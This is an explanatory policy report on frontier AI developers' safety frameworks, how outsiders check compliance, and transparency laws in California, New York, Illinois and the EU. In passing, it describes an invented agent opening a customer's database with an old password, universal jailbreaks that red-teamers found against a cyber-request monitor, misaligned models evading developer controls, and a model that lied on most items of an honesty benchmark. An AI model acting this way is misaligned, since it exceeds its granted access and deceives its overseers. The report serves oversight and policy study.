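# Pairing published AI safety frameworks with mandatory metrics and incident reports

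## What a safety framework says and what it leaves out

A safety framework is a document in which a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, sets out how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from those models. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, or it might escape its developer's control. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says such a document should outline the company's risk management practices and justify why those practices keep risk at an acceptable level.

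A safety framework mostly describes what a company intends to do when a model reaches a certain level of ability. Several laws now require large developers to publish one. People still disagree about whether the law should also require companies to provide figures on how far they carry out these plans, and to report when something goes wrong.

### How twelve companies came to publish one

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. The practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments held in May 2024. Sixteen companies from the United States, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" (*New voluntary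 commitments AI Seoul Summit*, Effective Altruism Forum) before the next summit, in France, but nobody could fine a company for missing that date.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. In the same month, METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories with nothing published, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

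The documents also change often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them since February 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Anyone checking whether the company kept a commitment must first establish which version applied at the time.

### What a typical framework contains

In the second version of its framework, which METR quotes at length, OpenAI lists the categories of risk it tracks, for example biological and chemical weapons. For each category, it defines capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the danger rises enough to require new precautions. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it helps a novice create a known threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 would. OpenAI tests its models against this threshold. If a model reaches it, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently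 minimize" the risk before release, along with security controls against theft of the model. At the higher "Critical" threshold, the company must have the safeguards in place during development. An internal group reviews and approves the analysis of how each kind of harm might come about.

Other companies follow roughly the same sequence, from risk category to threshold to safeguard, with some rules on governance (who decides and who oversees the decision). METR found that all twelve frameworks included measures against misuse of a released model and some form of internal or external oversight. Eleven covered the security of model weights, the numerical values a thief would need to copy to steal a trained model. Nine set capability thresholds, and only eight gave conditions under which the company would halt development. The dangers covered most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks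 and the automation of AI research. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that other harms, such as unlawful surveillance, get less attention.

Safety frameworks contain few numbers. Risk managers in aviation and nuclear power often work to an explicit limit on the probability of an accident, but Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers typically set no such limit. xAI and Magic tie thresholds to scores on benchmarks (standardised tests of a model's abilities), but these scores are only a proxy for the chance of harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the newest frameworks were more comprehensive than earlier ones, but that some still lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority.

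Stelling and colleagues, who scored the median framework at 18% of their ideal, describe a more exact framework. The developer would first state its risk tolerance, meaning the probability and severity of harm it will accept. It would then pair two measurable indicators, one for the level of risk and one for the strength of the safeguards. In an invented example, if a model correctly answers more than 60% of a set of questions about pathogen handling, the filters must block at least 99.5% of test attempts to extract such answers. A developer that could not meet the second figure would pause development or deployment until it could. Such a framework would make clear which results the company should report.

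### Policies, metrics and incident reports

Four kinds of information help show whether a company is managing its risks, and they are easy to confuse. The table compares them with their equivalents in a restaurant kitchen, using invented events and figures. An agent session here is one run of an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.

| Kind of information | Restaurant kitchen | Frontier developer |
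|---|---|---|
| Policy: what we will do | Staff will check the fridge temperature twice a day. | Automated monitors will review agent sessions for unauthorised actions. |
| Implementation metric: how much of it we did | Staff logged 640 of the year's 730 checks. | Monitors reviewed 82% of agent sessions last quarter. |
| Outcome metric: what happened | Four guests fell ill per 100,000 meals. | Monitors found 0.3 unauthorised actions per thousand sessions reviewed. |
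| Incident report: what went wrong in one case | On 9 June a door seal failed overnight and eleven guests ate spoiled fish. The kitchen has replaced the seal and fitted an alarm. | On 9 June an agent found an old password and opened a customer's database. The company has cancelled the password and narrowed the agent's access. |

A safety framework doesn't show whether the company follows it. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a framework's practical effect depends on how well, and how far, the company implements it. They add that outsiders have done little to assess compliance so far, partly because public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists. Companies can also be slow to do what they promised. At a summit held before Seoul's, at Bletchley Park in Britain, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had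 yet to give the British government's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Stelling and colleagues found that most developers attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps, including pausing development. Even with access to every internal record, a regulator could struggle to tell whether a company had broken a commitment worded this way.

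Even a precise policy that a company carries out in full can fail to prevent harm, because the safeguard may be poor or nobody may have foreseen the danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues for collecting reports of harm after release because even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious adverse outcome. Outcome metrics are needed for the same reason.

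Outcome metrics are weak evidence of safety when the feared event is rare, because a careless company can also go a year without a catastrophe by luck. They also depend on how closely the company monitors for incidents. Suppose two developers each run a million agent sessions. One monitors all of them and finds 50 unauthorised actions, while the other monitors a tenth and finds 8. The second developer's count is about six times lower, but its rate per million monitored sessions is higher, at 80 compared with 50. If the monitored sessions resemble the rest, the second developer has the worse record. Calculating the denominator of these rates, the number of monitored sessions, requires an implementation metric, the share of sessions monitored.

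An incident report gives the cause of a failure, which a rate per thousand sessions does not. If the cause was old passwords, an engineer at another company would know to look for them. But one report doesn't show how common the fault is, and a company with many reports may simply have more users or better detection.

### Who reads these documents

Regulators have the broadest needs. They must judge whether a framework meets the legal requirements and whether the company follows it, which requires access to the records behind the published text. They also need to learn of serious incidents while there is still time to act. Bengio and colleagues report that policymakers currently have limited information about how developers test and monitor for emerging risks, and about which safeguards work.

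Investors want to know how exposed a company is to AI-related losses. Figures help them if they are comparable between companies and from year to year. A business customer that builds a developer's model into its own product may take on operational and legal risks with it, as Stelling and colleagues point out, so it needs to hear quickly about a fault in the version it is running. Insurers price a risk from the frequency and size of losses, so a statement of good intentions is of little use to them, and a list of incidents without a denominator is not much better.

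Researchers often get the most value from details of individual failures and data on how people use models in practice. Bengio and colleagues consider the usage data relevant to judging whether safeguards work. Most of the public will not read any of this, but roughly three in four Californians said in a spring 2026 Carnegie Endowment survey that government should require testing of advanced models (cited in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, 2026). A short account that someone independent has checked would be more useful to most people.

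These needs conflict. The exact steps by which an agent got into a database would help both researchers and attackers. One public document is unlikely to serve everybody, so a regime may need a fuller version for the regulator.

### The main positions

Supporters of voluntary self-policing argue that developers know their systems better than any regulator does, and that detailed technical rules could be out of date soon after they take effect. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page voluntary accord. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the auditors' reports. The accord carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge, and publishing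 the results is not one of the four layers. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the voluntary Seoul commitments in 2024 but told Tech Monitor that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

Bommasani and colleagues, a group of academics and policy researchers, wrote the California Report in 2025 after Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on AI policy. They recommend a "trust but verify" approach, under which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the state makes sure that somebody else can check the claims. Tobacco companies had research linking smoking to disease but publicly cast doubt on it, and the group concluded from this that transparency is insufficient without independent verification. They proposed outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting adverse events.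 In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the approach as a way to produce evidence for later policy while the risks are still uncertain, though this is not an independent endorsement because Singer was also a lead writer of the original report. The approach's weak point is that companies design their own practices, so a company that writes an undemanding framework can easily pass verification.

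Supporters of fixed safety rules would remove that choice. In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers, with compulsory independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Newsom endorsed the plan in the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The plan combines these rules with disclosure, and would cut the time for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The legislature would still have to pass these recommendations, and the record is discouraging. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that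 the most pro-regulatory state proposals had failed to gain traction, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A legislature that acts before good evidence exists may also lock in rules that do not work.

The last position is that it is too early to require figures because the measures are immature. Microsoft's framework makes a related argument for qualitative thresholds, citing their flexibility at a time of "nascent and evolving understanding" of risk assessment. People with no product to sell have raised similar concerns. Bengio and colleagues list the measurement of severity and prevalence among the open gaps in the evidence, and Bommasani and colleagues note the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. A compulsory number that measures the wrong thing could mislead readers and give companies the wrong target. But Microsoft's argument concerns thresholds for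 what a model can do, and it applies only partly to other figures. Estimating the chance that a model contributes to a biological attack requires a theory of how such attacks happen. A company can use its own records to calculate the share of agent sessions it monitored, or the days it took to fix a known fault, provided that someone has defined a session and a fault.

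## Checking whether companies do what their frameworks say

Someone with no access to a company's records can still compare what it promised with what it has published since. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, did this for promises that sixteen companies made to the US government. With small changes, their procedure also works for safety frameworks:

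1. Extract each commitment in the company's own words, splitting any sentence that contains several. Record the version of the framework and its date.
2. Write down what evidence would show that the company kept the commitment, and what would show that it broke it. Wang and colleagues refined their criteria while they were scoring, but an assessor who fixes them beforehand will find it harder to bend them towards a favoured answer.
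3. Search the company's public documents, especially its system cards. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.
4. Mark the commitment as kept, broken or impossible to tell, and publish the passage behind each mark so that others can check it.

Many commitments apply only once a model reaches a capability threshold. Until then, the company can't keep or break them, so the assessor should list them separately instead of counting them as kept.

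### One commitment, worked through

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in the version of 15 April 2025, lists the precautions for each threshold. For "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at the High level in cybersecurity, they include safeguards "against misalignment" that meet OpenAI's High standard. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. If it is also good at hacking, it might get around the company's own controls while staff are using it.

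OpenAI could show that it kept this commitment by publishing a summary of its safeguards against misalignment and its finding that they met the standard when staff began using the model widely. An admission that the safeguards fell short during that use would be evidence that OpenAI had broken the commitment.

In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but could not rule this out and applied the classification as a precaution. Five months earlier, it had begun monitoring the models its staff used. The monitoring was asynchronous, so it reviewed a model's actions only afterwards and could not stop harm in progress. OpenAI acknowledges that this monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". The card summarises a completed report on misuse by outsiders, but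 on misalignment it mostly describes work in progress.

That suggests OpenAI broke its framework. In the same card, however, OpenAI calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and says it meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

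The framework partly supports OpenAI's reading. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the table column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. Even if an assessor accepts OpenAI's reading, the mark becomes "impossible to tell", because the company says it has no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. The evidence in the card is also mixed. OpenAI's simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", while the security lab Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in the lab's own test of multi-stage operations.

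The best course is to publish both marks and explain the dispute. "Broken" is the more defensible mark because it follows the text in force on the day of release. If the company's later explanation took priority, any company could settle a dispute in its own favour by reinterpreting the commitment in the release document.

Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made a public complaint along these lines, alleging that OpenAI had broken SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" and that its internal Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the judgement about autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. The California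 Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### What the published scorecards measure

Three groups have scored many companies at once. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had kept eight promises to the White House, which companies began making in July 2023. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the text of twelve safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute graded companies on a wider range of safety practices, including testing and whistleblower protection.

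| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | What companies had published by the end of 2024 | The wording of the frameworks | Public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a company survey |
| Coverage | 16 companies | 12 companies | 9 companies |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria | 37 indicators, graded by seven reviewers |
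| Middle result | Mean 53% | Median 18% | Median D- |
| Range | 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) | 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) | F (Mistral lowest) to C+ (Anthropic) |
| Weakest area | Security of model weights | Identifying risks | Plans for existential safety |

Wang and colleagues turned each promise into two to seven questions. For the security of model weights, they asked whether the company had described its cybersecurity practices, had a programme to detect insider threats and limited access to the staff who need it. Two researchers separately answered all 480 questions, 30 for each company. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the promises was a main cause of disagreement.

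The average score for weight security was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the individual company scores fit 17%.) The next weakest area was encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities, at 34%. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and audio, averaging 92%, but many got full marks only because they make no models that generate either. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%.

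Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found insufficient public evidence, so a zero can mean either that a company broke a promise or that outsiders cannot tell. A company that guards its model weights well but does not disclose this scores the same as one that does not guard them at all. Only one of the eight promises was to publish anything. The overall average of 53% therefore does not mean that companies broke almost half their promises.

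The scoring could also be generous. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The promise did not say what protecting children required, so the researchers credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies' frameworks say, not whether companies follow them, a limit they acknowledge in a section headed "Documented Commitments May Not Reflect Actual Practice". Their scores are therefore most useful for showing whether a framework contains anything an assessor could check. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

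The low scores are partly due to a demanding benchmark, which draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The largest gap was in governance, and companies could close much of it without waiting for better science.

The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest to measuring what companies do. Its section on risk assessment grades the tests companies have run, not their promises. The reviewers found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made public reassurances that did not match their companies' commercial behaviour or their positions on legislation. The institute concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to safety practice.

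The grades still depend heavily on judgement, since each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators. Some indicators also have little to do with keeping promises. For example, companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey, which five of the nine did. The institute campaigns for stronger limits on AI, so its grades are best read as the view of a well-informed critic.

None of the three studies audits whether companies follow their safety frameworks, so they do not fill the gap in outside checks noted in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

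### Broken, vague and rewritten promises

A promise is easiest to check when it contains a number. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes one from xAI. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. This is a critic's account, from the Midas Project's side of these disputes.

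xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher counters that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act as agents, as coding models often do. A numerical limit loses most of its force if the company can decide after the test which models it covers. To prevent this, a framework should list any exempt models in advance.

A missing document is also easy to spot. In July 2026 the Midas Project argued that the same company, now called SpaceXAI, may have broken California law by failing to publish transparency information, according to a passage on Grok 4.5 in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. Assessors making this kind of complaint need to record when they searched, because a company may publish the document late.

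More evidence may not show whether a company has kept a vague promise, such as OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk before release. OpenAI published unusually detailed results for GPT-5.3-Codex. Testers spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat an automated monitor that blocks dangerous cyber requests. They found six universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a safeguard on every request in a test set. The UK AI Security Institute developed another after about ten hours of manual work, though it needed repeated attempts and did not succeed every time.

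OpenAI said that it would fix the weaknesses. It judged the remaining risk to be sufficiently minimised because such techniques are hard to find and its other systems could still catch the people who used them. That may be right, but the framework sets no limit on the number of universal jailbreaks and no minimum time that a skilled tester should need to find one, so an assessor cannot mark the commitment as kept or broken. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier outside comparison of the framework with its predecessor, notes that the safeguards sections mostly gave no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

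Google's framework has a similar weakness. Gallagher reports that it promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

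If Google ran those evaluations before launch, it may well have kept its promise. The puzzle scores also do not establish whether the promise applied, because a large increase in them is not necessarily an increase in the abilities that would make a model dangerous. A usable commitment would specify which tests count and how large an increase triggers a new evaluation.

Companies can also change a promise before it binds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it could not meet its own safety requirements. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. An assessor who checked the company only against the new version would have no breach to report.

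Holden Karnofsky and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic have explained the decision. Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could force a costly slowdown. He did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Both statements appear in Gallagher's account.

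Karnofsky's argument matters for designing disclosure rules because a company that measures its own model has a reason to measure leniently when a bad result would have serious consequences for the company. Regulators could drop the penalty, or they could keep the pledge in place and have somebody else do the measuring. Kaplan's argument points towards rules that bind all the competitors at once.

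The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". They still gave Anthropic the highest grade for its framework, a B-, and the institute credited it with committing to third-party audits. A revision can improve some parts of a policy while weakening others, so the assessor should compare the two versions commitment by commitment and mark any missing from the new one as withdrawn. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders struggle to tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat.

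The assessor must also establish which document the law treats as binding. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, shortly before the law took effect. The pledge to pause was in the other, voluntary document. A company in this position can abandon its most important public promise without breaking the framework it filed to comply with the law.

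### What public documents cannot settle

When a commitment is marked "kept", this often means only that the company says it kept it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report. The public can check some commitments directly, such as a promise to publish a document, but for most others the public evidence is the company's own description of something outsiders could not observe.

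Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold evidence. A full account of how a developer protects its model weights, for example, would help a thief. OpenAI's system card summarises an internal safeguards report but leaves out some details, partly because they could be useful to attackers. Outsiders can't tell whether those details would strengthen or weaken the company's case. But Wang and colleagues found that at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of their questions on weight security, so the others could probably say more without endangering themselves.

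Even an accurate document may describe a safeguard without showing how consistently it operates. OpenAI writes that its monitoring covers all internal use of Codex through "standard scaffolds", the usual software for connecting a model to its tools. To judge the coverage, an assessor would need to know what share of internal use takes place outside those scaffolds, both at release and in later months, because a system card only describes the situation around the time of release. Suppose a company promises full monitoring and monitors every agent session when it launches a model, but only 60% of them six months later as use grows. It would have broken its promise, but its public documents could remain unchanged.

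Checks based on public evidence also favour companies that publish more, and disclosure appears to be shrinking. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score how much developers reveal about their main models. The average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new criteria and newly added companies, such as xAI, which scored 14. Where companies are publishing less, assessors will have to mark more commitments as impossible to verify, even if their conduct is unchanged.

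Wang and colleagues recommend that companies include a promise to report progress when they make commitments. For example, a company would publish what it had done about each commitment six months after making it. If truthful, these reports would distinguish companies that had not acted from those that had acted but not disclosed it. Confirming that a report was truthful would still require someone with access to the company's records.

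## What the law already makes developers publish

Frontier developers first published safety frameworks voluntarily. California has required the largest of them to do so since January 2026. New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted similar duties, and lawmakers in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed them. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on this kind of law, even though the US federal government has opposed state rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* points out that much of California's act codifies what the major companies already claimed to do. Under the act, however, they can no longer choose to stop publishing.

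### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines two groups of companies. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, and only they face the act's civil penalties.

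The act is about catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
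- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Automated discrimination and job losses fall outside this definition, so a framework need not mention them.

The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and risks from the company's own use of its models. The developer describes how it "approaches" each one. The act sets no minimum standard, but the developer must follow what it wrote. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, along with a justification. This gives outsiders part of the change log that Stelling and colleagues wanted.

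The transparency report is the closest public document to a report on implementation. Every frontier developer must publish one by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of the framework. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement.

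The item on "other steps" covers what the developer did, not what it plans to do, but the developer can answer it without giving any figures. If a developer's framework commits it to "appropriate" monitoring of agent sessions, for example, it could report that it monitored them appropriately without saying whether it monitored a fifth of the sessions or all of them.

After release, a developer must publish a new report only if it substantially modifies the model, and its own framework explains how it decides which changes are substantial. Disagreements like the one over Google's Deep Think update could therefore recur under the act.

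A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, however capable the model is, because the act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. A separate filing partly fills this gap. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. The office must restrict the summaries to staff who need to know, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law.

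A company whose monitoring fell behind as its staff used more agents might have to explain this to the state in a summary within months. But the act requires a summary of "any assessment", not a new assessment each quarter, so a developer that has assessed nothing new may have little to send. The act also doesn't specify what a summary must contain. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned this kind of internal use. A summary could have shown state officials OpenAI's reasoning, but the Midas Project, which made the complaint, would not have seen it.

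Developers may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The act doesn't require them to routinely send the full text to the state, so an official who wants to check a redaction has to ask for it.

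### New York and Illinois

California and New York were the first states to impose transparency duties on these developers, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The RAISE Act combines a published framework, transparency reports and incident reports, and its heaviest duties again fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. Unlike California, New York requires large developers to register with the state, and registration opened in November 2026. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, will oversee the law.

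Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. According to National Law Review, the statement contains the company's corporate identity, its business locations in Illinois, certain information about its owners, and contacts for the regulator to use. It does not cover how the company's safeguards perform.

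The duty to publish a framework starts a year later, on 1 January 2028. The framework must cover the same ten topics as California's, with the same annual review and 30-day deadline to disclose and justify a material change. The transparency reports are also nearly identical. A company operating in both states could probably write one set of documents for both.

Illinois goes further by requiring an annual independent audit, also from 2028. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the act. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report. Auditors will have to examine records of what the developer did to reach a well-founded opinion, so their reports may reveal more about implementation than any other public document under the state laws. How much they reveal will depend on the redactions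 and on whether auditors publish the figures behind their opinions.

KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the overlap between state laws could create a de facto national standard while there is no federal law. That is plausible for the topics a framework must cover, because a developer gains little from writing a different framework for each state. But not every state is copying the model. Tam's *United States* notes that Connecticut has adopted a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

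### The European Union

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for developers. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

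The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a company sends its safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It also submits a Model Report for each covered model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. In this report, the company describes the model, explains why it considers the risks acceptable, documents its evaluations and safeguards, and attaches any reports from independent evaluators. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret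 the results themselves. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report at least every six months.

A Model Report gives a regulator much more information than a Californian transparency report. An official who can read the model's answers may notice, for example, that an automated grader marked a dangerous answer as harmless. The AI Office also gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

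The public gets only summaries of signatories' frameworks and Model Reports, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Customers and outside researchers may therefore learn more about a model from the report its developer publishes to comply with California law than from these summaries.

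### No common metric

The table compares the four regimes. "Standardised safety metrics" means figures that every covered company must calculate in the same way.

| Regime | Safety framework | Standardised safety metrics | Incident reports | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Published, on ten topics | None | To the Office of Emergency Services | Not required, but developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
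| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published, close to California's | None | To the state | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 (framework and audits from 2028) | Published, on the same ten topics | None | To the emergency management agency and the Attorney General | Annual independent audit |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice (since August 2025) | Sent to the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | None | To the AI Office | Outside evaluation by default, with exceptions |

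SB 53 uses numbers to define which companies it covers and which risks count as catastrophic, and to set deadlines and maximum fines, but none of these numbers measures a safeguard. California's legislators wrote in the act's findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was required, yet the act standardises only the headings of the reports it makes mandatory.

The act gives no agency an express power to add metrics. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. The Office of Emergency Services has a little more room because it designs the mechanism companies use to file their summaries of internal risk, and it could include a question about monitoring coverage. A company could still answer in prose, because the act requires only a summary. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues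 include the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

The EU code requires each company to define its own measurable levels of risk. It also requires state-of-the-art evaluations but doesn't name a test that every company must run. EU rules do specify common quantities elsewhere. A form that accompanies the code has fields for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, and the number of computing operations. These figures don't measure safety, but they show that a regulator can prescribe a unit for this industry.

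Without common metrics, even a company that volunteers good figures can be hard to compare with its competitors. Suppose developer A reports that outside testers spent 200 hours attacking its safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, while developer B reports three universal jailbreaks in 1,500 hours. A's result is only weak evidence that its safeguards are stronger. B's testers found one jailbreak per 500 hours on average, so 200 hours of the same testing would be expected to find 0.4. If discoveries come at a steady random rate, the chance of finding none in 200 hours is e^(-0.4), or about 67%, so A would usually get a clean result even if its safeguards were as weak as B's. The two testing teams may also have differed in skill, access to the model, and what they counted as a jailbreak.

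Under the current laws, readers can still compare companies on whether they published on time, used outside evaluators and justified changes to their frameworks. They can also follow one company from release to release if it keeps measuring the same thing, which no state law requires. California's annual report on incidents, due from January 2027, won't help readers rank companies because the state must anonymise and aggregate the information.

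The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a strong argument against rules that dictate a particular safeguard, since a better one may appear within months. It is a weaker reason to leave metrics out for now, because rules on how to count don't dictate safeguards. A company that had to report the share of agent sessions it monitored could still monitor 10% of them, or replace its monitors with something better. The definition of a session could go out of date, though, so somebody would need the authority to revise it.

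### Proposals to go further

California's recommendations of 18 November 2026 combine state safety standards with mandatory independent testing. According to the Governor of California, companies would undergo this testing during training, development and deployment. Testing during training matters because SB 53 requires developers to publish results only when they release a model.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes how this would work. State-licensed organisations would turn the standards into testing procedures, assess each developer continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. That could produce comparable results for the first time, but only if the organisations used the same procedures. If each wrote its own, regulators would face the problem of developers A and B again, and results would also vary by tester. The public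 would still see only what the state chose to release.

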